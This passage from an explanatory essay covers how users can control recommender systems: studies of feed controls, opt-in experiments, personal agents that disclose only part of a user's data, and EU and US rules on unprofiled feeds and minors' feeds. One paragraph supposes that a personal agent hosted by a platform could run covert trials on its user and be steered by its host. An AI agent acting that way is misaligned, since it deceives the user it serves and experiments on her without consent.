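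What people say about control may not match how they behave. In *Personalised Recommendations in Mental Health Apps*, Pieritz, Khwaja and colleagues (2021) gave 218 people an app with 102 activities for a week. They randomly assigned some people to receive a recommended activity by email each day, and others to choose for themselves, with a general reminder and optional recommendations in the app. Participants said they preferred personalised guidance, but a blend of free choice and recommendations led to more use. They also strongly preferred filling in a questionnaire to sharing data from their phones, yet the data source made no difference to how much they used the app.

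The team told participants that the recommendations were personalised when none were, so that recommendation quality would not affect the results. The study therefore measured how people respond to the idea of personalised guidance, and good guidance might have made them use the app more. Using the app more also does not necessarily mean better mental health.

Even people who want controls may soon stop using them. In *Steering While It Speaks*, Ouilhet Olmos (2026) built a spoken morning briefing system and tested its controls on himself for four weeks. He steered five of seven briefings in the first week but only two of the remaining twelve, although the controls had worked every time he used them during playback. One person's experience proves little, but as the system's builder he had an unusually strong reason to keep using them.

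Larger trials show some continuing use of these controls. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports a 53-day test of a recommender whose users could switch between standard and more varied recommendations. Users changed their settings 248 times and told the system at least 79 times not to recommend something. The paper describes this as active engagement, although that is fewer than five settings changes a day across the group. People clicked on 65% of the standard recommendations and 62% of the more varied ones, and the paper concludes that variety works best as an option.

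Controls are therefore worth having, but they can't replace a good default. As Trattner points out, many people never open the settings. A company that offers excellent controls can still run whatever trials it likes on everyone who doesn't use them.

### Experiments that users choose to join

An opt-in experiment runs only if the user agrees to it. The walking app could offer to test which prompt works better for its user, tell her how long the test would take and let her stop at any time. She could also set conditions, such as testing only morning messages and never using the results to sell her anything.

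The app can disclose the experiment without ruining it. It can explain that it will alternate two kinds of message without announcing which comes next, and can show her the results at the end. She might still walk more because she knows she is in a trial, but if this affects both kinds of message equally, the comparison between them remains fair.

Opt-in trials are slower. If 20 of the app's 100 users volunteer, collecting 186 trials takes more than nine mornings instead of two, and all the burden falls on the volunteers. Volunteers may also respond differently from other users. Suppose B's success rate is 0.2 higher than A's among the fifth of users who volunteer, and no higher among the rest. The trial would show an advantage of 0.2, but the average across all users would be only 0.04. This difference matters a great deal if the company wants one policy for everybody, but much less if it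 wants the best prompt for a volunteer, because the data then come from the people who will benefit.

Users deciding whether to agree to a trial also need to consider who else can see it. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) starts from the fact that outside trackers can infer a person's interests from what a website shows her. If a bookshop always recommends fantasy novels to customers who like them, a tracker can infer a customer's taste from her recommendations, but random trials make this inference less reliable.

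With two prompts and the epsilon-greedy rule, an app with an exploration rate of 0.1 sends the prompt it considers better 95% of the time. An outsider who sees a prompt can therefore infer, at odds of 19 to 1, that it is the one the app considers better for that user. At a rate of 0.5, the odds fall to 3 to 1. More exploration hides the user model better but gives the user more prompts that look worse for her. It also protects her only from outsiders, since the company that runs the trial still records everything.

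### Personal agents that reveal only part of the data

A user could also keep her data away from the company and have her own software handle it. *Recommender Systems Should Move Beyond Platform-Centric Ranking*, a 2026 position paper by Yuan, He and colleagues, proposes personal agents that would do this. Someone who wants a quiet vegetarian dinner after nine could have her agent ask a booking service only about free tables, a local friend only about the atmosphere and a vegetarian community only about the food. No source would learn the whole request, and the agent would keep a record of what it had told each one.

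They tested part of this idea on 200 difficult restaurant requests based on Yelp data. For each request, the agent had to find the one suitable restaurant among ten. Some of the others had high ratings but broke one of the user's conditions. They counted how often the right restaurant came in the top three and scored how much information the agent disclosed.

| Method | Right restaurant in top three | Disclosure score |
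|---|---|---|
| Platform's own ranking | 23.0% | – |
| Language model using only the platform's data | 67.5% | – |
| All five sources, full disclosure | 69.0% | 68.2 |
| All five sources, limited disclosure | 70.5% | 14.9 |
| Three selected sources, full disclosure | 71.5% | 37.7 |
| Three selected sources, limited disclosure | 74.0% | 8.8 |

Limiting disclosure cut the disclosure score by 77 to 78% without making the recommendations worse. Most of the improvement over the platform's ranking came from adding a language model, which needed no other sources. The best agent found the right restaurant in 13 more of the 200 cases than the language model alone, and Yuan and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from small differences. The sources were simulated, and the team set the disclosure weights by hand.

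An agent can draw on data that no single company holds. *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (2026) describes an agent that reorders a platform's ranked list using records from other services, with the user's permission. The platform can't access those records, and the agent can't access the patterns the platform has found across all its users. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) notes that EU law already gives people a right to obtain their personal data in a machine-readable form, and argues that language models finally make this right useful because they can read data in many formats.

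An agent might hold a user's medical records and calendar and tell the walking app only that she should avoid hills this week. The app could still learn which prompts she responds to. But if every user's agent withheld the reason, the app could not discover that people with bad knees do better with A. It would need more trials on each of them to reach the same result, so withholding data can increase experimentation.

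Agents also concentrate the data they are supposed to protect. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) warns that an agent with someone's history from every platform creates unprecedented privacy risks. Yuan and colleagues add that a user-facing agent isn't necessarily under the user's control, since a platform or model developer may host it and influence what it recommends. Such an agent could run its own covert trials, with far more data than any single app has. It would help if the agent's owner were separate from the companies the agent deals with, and if users could move their settings to another provider.

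### Legal rights to an unprofiled feed

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users some control. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them. A platform that offers several ways of ordering a feed must make the choice between them directly accessible. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's interests. Trattner notes that neither article creates a general right to a full reset.

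Article 38 limits how a company orders the feed but not what it records. Subject to data-protection law, the company can still log what a user opens on an unprofiled feed and test a new layout on her. It loses evidence of how she would respond to posts picked for her. The people who choose this feed are also not a neutral comparison group.

In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a direct and simple way to choose an unprofiled feed, and to keep that choice in place. Until then, the apps had returned to the profiled feed when people closed and reopened them. Meta said it would appeal. Bits of Freedom, the digital-rights group that brought the case, reported in August 2026 that it had won twice and had spent months using Meta's platforms to check whether the company was obeying the court (*Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan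 Meta*, 2026). A lasting choice affects what Meta can learn, since an app that keeps returning to the profiled feed also keeps collecting users' reactions to it.

European rules may go further. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete and permanent feed resets, and feedback controls with quick and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to assess whether platforms comply with the Digital Services Act. Such a reset would remove what a system had inferred about a child but would not stop the system from learning again. As of November 2026, the Commission was still preparing the Digital Fairness Act, which may add rules on unfair personalisation but does not yet limit what systems can learn.

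Some US states restrict minors' feeds more directly. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, bar social media companies from basing minors' feeds on data about them unless a parent consents. Both laws make exceptions for posts a minor has expressly requested and for accounts they follow. Without that consent, a company can therefore order a minor's feed using what they tell it, but not how long they linger on a video. An industry group challenged California's law on free-speech grounds, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand.

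Limits for minors can require companies to learn more about everyone. As enacted, California's law applies from January 2027 to any user whom a company hasn't reasonably determined to be an adult, so a company must establish an adult's age before it can keep personalising her feed. Meta is also changing its age checks after a New Mexico judge ordered it in August 2026 to pay $567 million and alter how young people can use its platforms. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Here's what is changing for teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026) reports that Meta planned to introduce new features within six months, while changes to age verification could take up to a year.
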